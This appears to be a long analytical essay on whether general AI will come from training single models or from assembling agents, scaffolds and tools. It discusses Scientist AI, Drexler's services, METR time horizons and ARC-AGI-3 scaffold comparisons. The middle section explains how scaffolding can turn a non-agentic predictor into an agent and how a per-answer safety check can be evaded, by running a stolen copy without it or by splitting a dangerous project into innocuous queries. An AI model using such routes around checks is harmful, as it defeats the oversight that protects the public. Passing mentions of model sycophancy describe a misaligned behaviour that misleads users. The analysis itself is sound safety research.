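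The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools. People are slow, so a firm that waits for a person to approve each step will fall behind one that doesn't. Branwen also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what data to collect, what to try next and how to use its computing time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Drexler's report in 2019, also doubted that separate services would keep up with unified agents.

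Drexler replies that the point about speed applies to some decisions much more than others. In his view, people in markets and on battlefields may face pressure to hand over tactical control, because fast reactions are valuable there. They face little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and allow more time, and where people can assess the advice they get. For example, a traveller may let the software change her travel day from Friday to Thursday but still choose Lisbon as the destination herself.

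The two kinds of decision are harder to keep apart when agents work for longer. An AI that spends days converting a large codebase will settle many questions that a manager might once have decided. People can hand over strategy gradually in this way.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues answered the point about learning by arguing that a system can choose good experiments without being an agent. It estimates how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, and people then run the most informative ones. This is a good answer for a laboratory that runs a few expensive experiments, but a weaker one for fixing software, where each small change produces a result at once and waiting for a person would take up most of the time.

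They mostly agree with Branwen about the economic pressure. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of $10 quadrillion, and they expect competition between companies and between countries to favor more autonomous systems. They think only global coordination can solve this, and hope that a safe way to get many of the benefits would make coordination easier. Meanwhile, they propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the actions of other people's agents.

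Hyland and colleagues think the EU's AI Act might lead firms to prefer small specialists, since it places its heaviest duties for models on general-purpose ones. But the incentive disappears if the "specialists" all run on one large general model.

By 2026 the market has largely moved to agents, as the sharp rise in their deployment during 2025 shows. Work on non-agentic AI is tiny in comparison. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero, which develops non-agentic AI, had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in funding. Hyland and colleagues accept that their approach is not the default either, since networks of agents are growing around systems that nobody designed to be bounded.

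Branwen's forecast of what companies would build has held up well. Drexler called the incentives to build risky agents "remarkably small", but he meant agents that rewrite themselves without limit, and he expected demand for systems that plan and act. Companies' choice to build agents doesn't settle whether a non-agentic system could match an agent's general ability, because no one has yet built a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models.

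### Building a non-agent and keeping it one

Evidence that somebody could build a generally capable system that pursues no goals is not evidence that the system would stay that way once other people could add to it. People who debate these designs often treat the two claims as one.

The first claim is plausible but unproven. Narrow examples already exist, such as a translation program. For general ability, the case rests mostly on the Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that its methods for inferring theories had been tried only on short theories in particular fields. The 2026 theorem gives a reason to think that training could avoid producing hidden goals if the theorem's assumptions hold. The paper presenting it also concedes that the network might contain beliefs it cannot express in words, which its written explanations would not reveal.

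The Scientist AI's designers reject the second claim. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how a user could turn it into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user writes a program that queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the new observations in the next query. Even a program that only picks the option the predictor rates most likely to succeed is already planning. The predictor doesn't have to change, because the scaffold supplies the rest, as it did for the trip booker. The 2026 paper likewise states that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

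The proposed defence, the check that withholds dangerous answers, is also part of the surrounding software. A company that runs the predictor on its own servers can apply the check to every question, but a thief with a copy of the predictor can run it without the check.

Even when the check works as intended, it is also limited because it covers only one answer at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect. Their argument depends on the further assumption that the whole sequence stays within the safety limit, and they leave open whether the safety of one predictor carries over to several that interact. Somebody assembling an agent could ask thousands of ordinary questions about prices, timetables and what a supplier would probably accept, and few of them would look dangerous even if the project as a whole was.

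The other two designs have the same weakness. A client can connect Drexler's services to an orchestrator that pursues whatever the client wants. The limits in a bounded multi-agent system last only as long as somebody enforces the permissions. A user who gives one capable agent access to all the specialists removes the main safeguard without altering any specialist. Bengio and colleagues conclude that security, regulation and international treaties are needed as well as technical measures.

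LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the formal paper, describes agentic extensions as the direction of LawZero's current research. LawZero plans to keep the agency out of the predictor and put it in separate code that people can audit. This is reasonable when the same organisation controls both parts, but if a customer writes the code, the customer may be the only one who could audit it.

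## The case that general ability comes from training, or needs something other than language models

LawZero wants to keep agency in code outside the model. Most AI companies have instead trained their models to plan, use tools and correct their own mistakes. In 2023, the software around the model, called a scaffold, had to arrange all of this. Some researchers, including Noam Brown of OpenAI, conclude that general ability comes from training and that most scaffolds are temporary.

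Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus also doubt that combining language models is the decisive step toward general intelligence, but they don't expect training language models to produce it either. They think these models lack something that no way of combining them can provide.

### Why the agent loops of 2023 failed

Suppose the trip booker runs in a loop like AutoGPT's and needs 20 correct steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and nothing catches the mistakes. The chance of a good trip is then

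$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To succeed on 95% of trips, the model would have to get about 99.7% of the steps right.

AutoGPT's judging calls should have caught some mistakes, but they also used GPT-4, only with a different prompt, so they probably shared the blind spots behind those mistakes. If a judging call wrongly confirmed that the hotel was booked, that statement entered the record and later calls built on it. If it wrongly marked a search as failed, the program searched again, which could cause the endless loops AutoGPT became known for.

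Training hadn't prepared GPT-4 for this kind of work. OpenAI had trained it to predict text and to give replies that people liked, and a model can do well at both without finishing a long task. GPT-4 may also have been too weak. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview, Brown argued that a model needs a certain level of ability before extra thinking helps it much. He said a pigeon could think about chess for a thousand years without getting better at it.

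If the loops failed because GPT-4 had no training as an agent, non-agentic models are poor components for a general system. But if GPT-4 made too many mistakes, a much stronger model that still only predicts might succeed in the same loop. The history doesn't show which explanation is right, because developers made their models stronger and trained them as agents during the same few years. A cleaner test would be to put a very strong predictor with no agent training, such as a full-scale Scientist AI, into a loop like AutoGPT's.

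### How the scaffold's work moved into the model

Reasoning was the first ability to move from prompts and chained calls into training. Engineers used to get better answers from GPT-4 by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt, or by chaining calls to draft, criticise and revise an answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did much of this inside a single reply. In training, the model wrote out long workings before it answered, and reinforcement learning made the kinds of working that led to good answers more likely. It learned to go through cases, rule some out and build on earlier findings without anyone writing a prompt for each habit.

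Brown had seen that in games such as poker, letting a program think before it acted helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. The gains in language were less even. The researchers behind o1 told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that o1 was better than earlier models at some tasks but not all.

Brown told Latent Space that engineers had put a lot of work into scaffolds that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. A reasoning model could answer the same question without a scaffold, and adding the old one often made the result worse. He expected the scaffolds people were then building around reasoning models to be "washed away by scale" too.

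Developers then trained models on whole tasks. The model gets a browser or a code repository, takes an action, reads the result and acts again, and the reward depends on whether the task succeeded. Over thousands of failed commands, it learns which responses to failure tend to work. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect called reasoning a precursor to agents of this kind in Latent Space's *Multi-Turn RL for Multi-Hour Agents*.

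Working in groups came last. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how Anthropic's research tool depended on a long prompt that set the agents' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI predicted that such prompts would become unnecessary, as "let's think step by step" had, because companies would train models to make these decisions themselves.

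OpenAI has since done so. Brown discussed its method in a September 2026 interview, which 林 (2026) translated into Chinese in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*. With an ordinary orchestrator, workers usually can't talk to each other, and a worker that doesn't understand its instructions has to either guess or stop and ask. OpenAI instead gives its agents a few basic tools, mainly one that puts a message straight into another agent's context, and trains them in environments where several agents work together. The agents formed hierarchies, with something like middle managers. Nobody had specified these, but OpenAI had given some guidance about sensible communication, and the models had been trained on a lot of writing about how people organise themselves.

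Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) note in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper on the economics of AI, that such training also easily settles into a state where the agents ignore each other and work alone. But hand-written structure may not be much better. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build games for 12 hours, the games were bad, and it made little difference whether the prompt assigned roles, appointed a chief executive or just told the agents to form teams.

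Brown's forecast about scaffolds holds for prompts that tell a model how to think, but not for the software that stores files, runs searches and delivers messages. OpenAI itself began selling such software to developers in September 2026. The news site The Decoder still attributes success to the model, the tools and the scaffold together.

The same history also gives some support to the opposing view. Chained calls to language models produced a rough kind of reasoning before o1 did, and hand-written programs divided work among teams of models before anyone trained models to do it. Training then made both abilities more efficient and reliable. If general ability follows this pattern, an assembled system could reach it first, though perhaps only by a year or so and in a clumsy form.

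### Brown's estimate

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the interview that 林 translated, 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. At the same pace, a single agent would have needed 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

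Brown, who works on multi-agent systems, said he wouldn't give them even 10% of the credit for this result, although it appears to show the success of combining models. He thinks OpenAI succeeded because it had a very strong general model that could run for a long time and think in parallel. Imas and colleagues say his estimate covers "recent frontier breakthroughs", but in the interview Brown was talking only about this one result.

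The figure is a judgement, and Brown was open about how little evidence supports it. OpenAI had not tried the problem with a single agent, and its published comparisons stopped at about 16 agents. A share of the credit is also hard to define here. Ten thousand copies of a weak model would have proved nothing, and one copy of the strong model might have taken a century, so the contributions of the model's strength and the number of copies multiply, and there is no unique way to divide them.

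Brown seems to treat parallel work as a way of getting more thinking time, and to count only the gains from cooperation as the multi-agent part. On that reading, a figure under 10% is plausible. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, likewise finds that extra agents add much more speed than ability on harder problems. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a related finding in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. However, an assessment of what an assembled system can do should also count speed, because a proof that takes a century is of no use to the people who wanted it.

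Brown, a leading advocate of training, holds that combining AIs has contributed little so far, but he expects it to matter more in future. He told Latent Space that today's AIs are like cavemen, who had the same brains as the people who later went to the moon but lacked thousands of years of cooperation and competition. He thinks billions of AIs building on each other's work could go far beyond what any present system can do.

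### What tests of each new model should reveal

If general ability comes from training, it will appear in a model that a known company made on purpose and can test before release. Testers would still need to give the model ordinary tools and a simple loop, but they wouldn't have to search the economy for a network that nobody designed. An unknown system would then be the least likely of the three ways to go unnoticed, at least for the first AGI.

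The company could still be slow to recognize what it had, even with a good trend to forecast from. Brown measured mathematical tasks by how long they take a person. The time that models could match had been growing about tenfold a year, from 5 seconds for school word problems to a minute, then 10 minutes, then about 100 minutes for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. 许 reports in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员：除了自我进化，更可怕的是AI正学会“隐藏自己* that this trend led Brown to expect a Millennium Prize solution in about 2028. His own company, OpenAI, had one in 2026 from a model it had not released, and people outside the company had less evidence than he did.

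Tests of a single copy would also miss how well a model works with other copies. Imas and colleagues separate competence, which is how good an agent is at its tasks, from coordination, which is how well output holds up as a team grows. In their worked example, output per worker is highest when a firm has

$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-\bar{y}_*} - 1$$

workers, where $\bar{y}_*$ is the team's average coordination and $\phi = 1.75$ sets the gains from dividing up the work. Coordination of 0.75 gives a best size of 6. At 0.97 it is about 57, and at 1 or above there is no limit. The agents' scores on individual tasks can be identical in all three cases.

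These numbers are invented to show how the model works, and nobody has measured an AI's coordination on this scale. Suppose a developer trains a new model mainly to cooperate better. Tests of one copy at a time might show hardly any progress, even though a customer who runs a thousand copies together gets a system with quite new abilities. The training view therefore implies that tests should include groups of copies, which are themselves assembled systems.

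### How far training can reach

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score results, and mathematics suits it because software can easily check a formal proof. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) describes the argument after OpenAI's model Astra produced machine-checked proofs that nonsofic groups exist, which settled an open question about infinite groups. The commentator Nicolas Bustamante expected rapid progress in every field where answers can be verified. Max Spero replied that checking by computer is very different from running physical experiments, which take time, or measuring human preferences, which change. Samuel Hammond thought results in most fields could be verified in principle and that the real difference was the cost of doing so.

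Hammond's version fits the evidence best. Models have improved at some things that are hard to score. Brown's example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes long reports, a task with no simple right answer. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the OpenAI team that reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad also used general reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof tools.

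But slow feedback can still be a serious barrier to training. Brown points out that it takes a long time to find out whether a drug extends human life. Training may therefore produce ability in some fields before others, starting with those where feedback is quick. In the slower fields, people may rely for years on models connected to specialised tools and human experts, which would give a patchwork of these systems some time to develop.

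### LeCun and the physical world

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers language models a dead end. He says they lack what he calls a world model, which predicts what will happen in an environment, including the effects of the system's own actions. A system with a world model can try out an action internally before taking it. LeCun left Meta to build world models at his company AMI.

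His latest argument, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), is a calculation. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to between 20 and 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

$$3\times 10^{13} \times 3 \text{ bytes} \approx 90 \text{ TB}$$

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

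A small child has taken in about as much raw data through the eyes as the largest language models are trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, so the byte count overstates how much a child could learn from the data. People who are blind from birth get none of this data and grow up just as intelligent. The calculation does show that text-only training leaves a huge supply of data unused.

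LeCun made a better case in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argued that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a job without being trained for it. He accepted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, but he thinks this is because those fields consist of fairly predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world.

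Because of that concession, the Navier–Stokes and group theory results don't refute him. They are little evidence of whether a model understands what happens to a glass pushed off a table. They are harder to reconcile with another objection that IT之家 mentions alongside his. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. One could defend Zahavy's view by saying that long searches found these proofs without any leap, but then it is hard to say what does require one.

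The mathematics does show how much a system can do without what LeCun considers necessary. The Singapore definition of AGI covers cognitive work and remote jobs, so a system could satisfy it without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun may be right about the physical world, and people may still call a system built from language models AGI.

Interactive puzzles such as ARC-AGI-3, where the player gets no instructions and has to learn the rules by acting, bear more directly on his point than proofs do. But a model that did well on them would have mastered small artificial worlds on a screen, which have no friction or weight.

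Unlike LeCun, Brown thinks training already gives language models a world model as they get larger, without anyone building one in, much as they come to understand that people have motives. Even if he is right about the parts of the world that people write about, the models may still lack what people never write down, such as how hard to grip an egg.

Developers can also train models on images and video, so the objection to text alone doesn't apply to every current model. But in a September 2026 lecture, reported in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun dismissed predicting pixels as the wrong problem. His own designs predict an abstract summary of the next scene and leave out unpredictable details.

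If he is right, adding more language models wouldn't help. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to make up for each other's weaknesses, but they can only do that when their weaknesses differ, and models that learned from the same text would all share this one.

### Marcus and explicit rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than 20 years that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules, like those in algebra or an ordinary computer program. A network trained on many sums may get most new ones right, but a program that contains the rule for addition gets them all right. He prefers neurosymbolic systems, which combine a network with parts that manipulate symbols.

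Marcus's current complaints are largely practical. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeats his warning that language models are unreliable and cites studies in which companies got little return from them. He allows that the models may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions investors are spending. Poor returns are weak evidence about intelligence, because a firm can fail to profit from a very capable system. Unreliability is more directly relevant to intelligence, as the calculation about the 20-step trip shows.

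Some experimental evidence supports combining neural networks with search. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program without a neural network for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. It searches for the shortest program that reproduces the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either scored alone.

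But the result doesn't show that symbols were crucial, because combining any two solvers that fail on different puzzles would help. The contest also limits computing power, which keeps the largest language models out.

The mathematical results of 2026 can support either side. In the results that a proof checker confirmed, a neural network and a symbolic program each did part of the work, which is roughly what Marcus recommends. The Olympiad team succeeded without a proof checker. Symbolic tools may do more to make results trustworthy than to make them possible.

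Marcus's objection also counts less against assembling a general intelligence than LeCun's does. It rules out one made only of language models, but nearly every assembled system also contains ordinary code. Even the trip booker uses a program to add up the bill. If general intelligence also needs explicit rules, scaffolds have been supplying some of them since 2023.

### Chang's coordination layer

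Edward Chang of Stanford accepts much of this criticism but thinks language models are necessary for general intelligence, though insufficient. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, agrees with LeCun that a language model only does System 1 thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast and automatic judgement. He proposes to build the missing System 2, which is slow and deliberate thinking, as a layer above the model.

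The layer has four levels. The lowest uses examples and instructions to call up the right patterns from the model. The second checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. The third records commitments and contradictions so the system can undo a bad step. The top level manages several agents and controls when they should agree, revise or refuse to answer.

Chang's evidence for the lowest level is a neat experiment. He gave models two examples in which a minus sign meant plus, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, and then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model he tested switched from 5 to 11. He explains the switch with a score for each rule that the model might follow:

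$$S = \rho_d - d_r - \gamma \log k$$

Here $\rho_d$ is how strongly the examples evoke the rule, $d_r$ is how unstable the model's answers are when the input changes slightly, and the last term is a penalty that grows with the number of examples $k$. The model follows whichever rule scores higher. Two examples were enough to make the model use the new meaning instead of the one it had learned from billions of sums, but too many examples can undo the gain.

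This shows that a little context can redirect a model, but not that the model already contains everything a general intelligence needs, a claim LeCun disputes. Chang replies that a world model would add more patterns without deciding which ones to use, what counts as evidence or when to stop. That is a fair point about what world models leave out, but the patterns they add could still be necessary.

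One of Chang's own examples supports LeCun's view. A child can learn the word "cat" from three or four photos because she has already seen so many animals. With a rare animal, even ten photos may not be enough, and a child who has never come across anything like a pangolin can't identify one. The same would apply to a language model if text contains too little about how objects move and break, because a coordination layer can only call up patterns the model has already learned.

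Chang also has to answer Brown's likely objection that training will absorb this layer as it absorbed the earlier ones. Chang claims that training on reasoning produces only a more fluent imitation of deliberation. He reports that sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, rose with capability across OpenAI's GPT-5 models and reached 11.4% for GPT-5.1. That is a real failing, but the models are about a year old, and one company's results don't establish the limits of training. OpenAI's agents have since learned to divide up work and check each other, which covers part of what Chang assigns to his upper levels.

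His argument about the record of commitments is stronger, because something outside the model has to store what the system decided last week, however good the training was.

If Chang is right, general ability would show up only when somebody tested the model and the layer together, which is close to what the advocates of assembly expect. But his layer is a carefully designed system of audits, records and rules for refusing. A team that built one would be checking its results constantly, so nobody is likely to build one by accident.

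## How much tools, memory and control software add to one model

Chang expects a layer of software to supply much of what language models lack, while Brown expects training to make most such layers unnecessary. To find out how much a layer adds, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the software around it. The best-known measures of AI progress score whole systems, so they don't separate the software's contribution from the model's.

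### Freelance projects and week-long tasks

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, including product designs, architectural plans and data analyses. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system gets the brief and the files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

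The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%. That would be a rise from about 6 acceptable results to about 95 on the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring. The older Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

The index excludes work that involves talking to the client or waiting weeks to see whether something succeeded, so 41.3% is not a share of all remote jobs. Developers can also use any scaffold. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 probably came mostly from the model, but only if Anthropic ran both in similar scaffolds.

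METR measures something different. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated page, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve to each AI system's results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the expert's time, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than the expert, so the horizon is not how long they can work unattended. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the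 rest.

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) says that the leading models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

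The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried other ways of handling uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so an estimated horizon of one 40-hour week could really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

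These long horizons also apply mainly to work that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Before each measurement, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable scaffold. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the resulting time horizon depends on both the model and the scaffold, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

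### Estimates from 2023

In the year of AutoGPT, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a number on such improvements. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same gain. If a model trained with computation $C$ performs as well with an add-on as a plain model trained with $C'$, the compute-equivalent gain is

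$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Their clearest example is Toolformer, a small model that could use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The tools therefore helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation. On many tests, asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to a more than 9-fold increase. An agent program that handed subtasks to copies of the model and let it learn from its mistakes was equivalent to a more than 10-fold increase on a programming test, but cost about 80 times as much to run.

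Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues looked at had a gain above 5. These figures can be misleading because a technique may help with only some tasks, whereas more training tends to help with almost all of them. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training would, but it wouldn't help the model write a poem. Davidson and colleagues also worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. Some of the techniques involved extra training as well as scaffolding. Toolformer's developers trained it further to use its tools, although this added only about 0.1% to the original training.

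In 2023, enthusiasts expected the gains from different add-ons to multiply. Davidson and colleagues found that researchers had sometimes combined techniques successfully, but did not determine how large the combined gain could get or whether the gains would persist as models grew.

### One model, two scaffolds: ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took, so it rewards learning quickly as well as finishing.

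Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of their games and attributed the failures to poor reasoning. In one game, Opus passed the first level despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered.

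OpenAI later found a fault in the set-up as well. Its newer model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved open conjectures in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol writes out private reasoning before each action, and that ARC Prize's standard scaffold deleted this reasoning after each action. On the next turn the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

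OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of dropping old messages, it used compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, as in Codex. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It doesn't give a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell which mattered more.

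ARC Prize then ran both kinds of scaffold itself on GPT-6 Astra, using games it doesn't publish. Its standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model writes for later use. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between calls and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores at every setting for how much the model reasons before it replies:

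| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score in the provider's scaffold also cost less to achieve than the best score in the standard scaffold, $18,817 against $26,098. The reasoning setting hardly mattered in the provider's scaffold. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points more there than at maximum reasoning in the standard scaffold.

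TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%, because both scores came from the same scaffold. News coverage at first compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different scaffold. Replacing Sol with Astra on the same scaffold added about 55 points, and changing the scaffold raised Astra's best score by about 37 points. The gain from the scaffold was smaller than the gain from the new model, but it was still far more than most new models gain on a test.

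### Adding ability or revealing it

One could say that the provider's scaffold added to Astra's ability, as a calculator does when it works out a sum that the model would get wrong. One could also say that Astra was this capable all along and only needed the memory it had learned to rely on, which the standard scaffold took away.

Several observations favour the second reading. OpenAI trains and sells its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the standard scaffold put them in conditions they weren't trained for. The provider's scaffold contains no rules of the games, no hints and no program for solving them. It carries forward only records of play and text the model wrote. The drop in the amount of text also fits this reading, because a model that can read its earlier conclusions doesn't have to reach them again on every turn.

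Astra's play in the standard scaffold supports the same conclusion. Astra made up for some of the lost memory by writing unusually dense notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. The notes recorded the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and the next few moves. A model that takes better notes needs less help from the software, which may explain part of Astra's lead over Sol.

A similar cause may explain why Astra did worse with the low setting than with no private reasoning in the standard scaffold. With private reasoning switched off, it may have done more of its reasoning in the visible notes, which the scaffold kept. This is a guess, since ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation.

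But the row for no reasoning also supports the opposite reading. If that setting does switch off private reasoning, the provider's scaffold had little reasoning to preserve, yet it still raised the score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain must then have come from a fuller record of the game. A language model can't keep such a record between calls, so the software supplied something the model lacks.

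Other companies got similar results with their own scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA put the same model in AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up programs for its chips, and completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. AVO keeps a lasting memory, and its supervisor suggests another approach after long unproductive stretches. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building agents, report 99.95% with Opus 5 and their own scaffold.

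A supervisor that detects when the main agent is stuck does some of what the loops of 2023 were meant to do, and this looks more like added ability. But NVIDIA warns against treating the 70-point difference as AVO's contribution. NVIDIA's run also used a different reasoning setting, and AVO differs from ARC Prize's scaffold in many ways. The two results do show that strong play doesn't depend on memory features built by the model's own developer.

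Software clearly adds ability when it lets the model run code. In a third scaffold, called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for routes through a maze and predict where moving guards would go. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no computer to program. It defends the standard scaffold because it gives every model the same plain interface with all the information needed to solve the games, which ARC Prize thinks should be enough for a future AGI.

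On balance, the OpenAI results mostly show software revealing ability, because the standard scaffold made the model forget its theory of the game after every move, which didn't happen to human testers. But the better scaffold reveals the ability of a model with a memory, and that memory always comes from software. The lower score is therefore a reasonable choice for somebody who wants to know what the weights alone contain, while the higher score is more relevant to what a customer could do with Astra.

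This difference also affects forecasts. If scaffolds mostly reveal abilities the model gained in training, the model sets the limit, and its developer can find most of those abilities by testing it with the developer's own software. If scaffolds mostly add new abilities, outsiders could keep raising the limit long after release. And if these gains depended on habits that OpenAI had trained into its models, they are weak evidence of what the same memory would do for a model that was never trained as an agent.

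### Loops that check candidate answers

Some scaffolds have the model produce candidate solutions, test them, and use the results to make better ones until something outside the model confirms an answer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this a refinement loop and describes it as the central theme of progress in 2025.

This works well on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the games. Each puzzle gives examples as pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Because the examples include their answers, a loop can test a proposed rule on them before giving a final answer. A company called Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

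Simple probability explains much of the appeal. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of being right, the attempts are independent and the check never errs, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p = 0.1$ of being right, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is right is about 88%. Repeated attempts can therefore get the right answer most of the time from a model that is usually wrong, provided that something reliably recognises the right answer.

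When $p$ is zero, though, retrying doesn't help. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time but never solved about a third of the tasks. A perfect check and endless retries would therefore raise its success rate only to about two thirds. A loop can do better only if the check also gives the model information, such as an error message that points to the faulty step.

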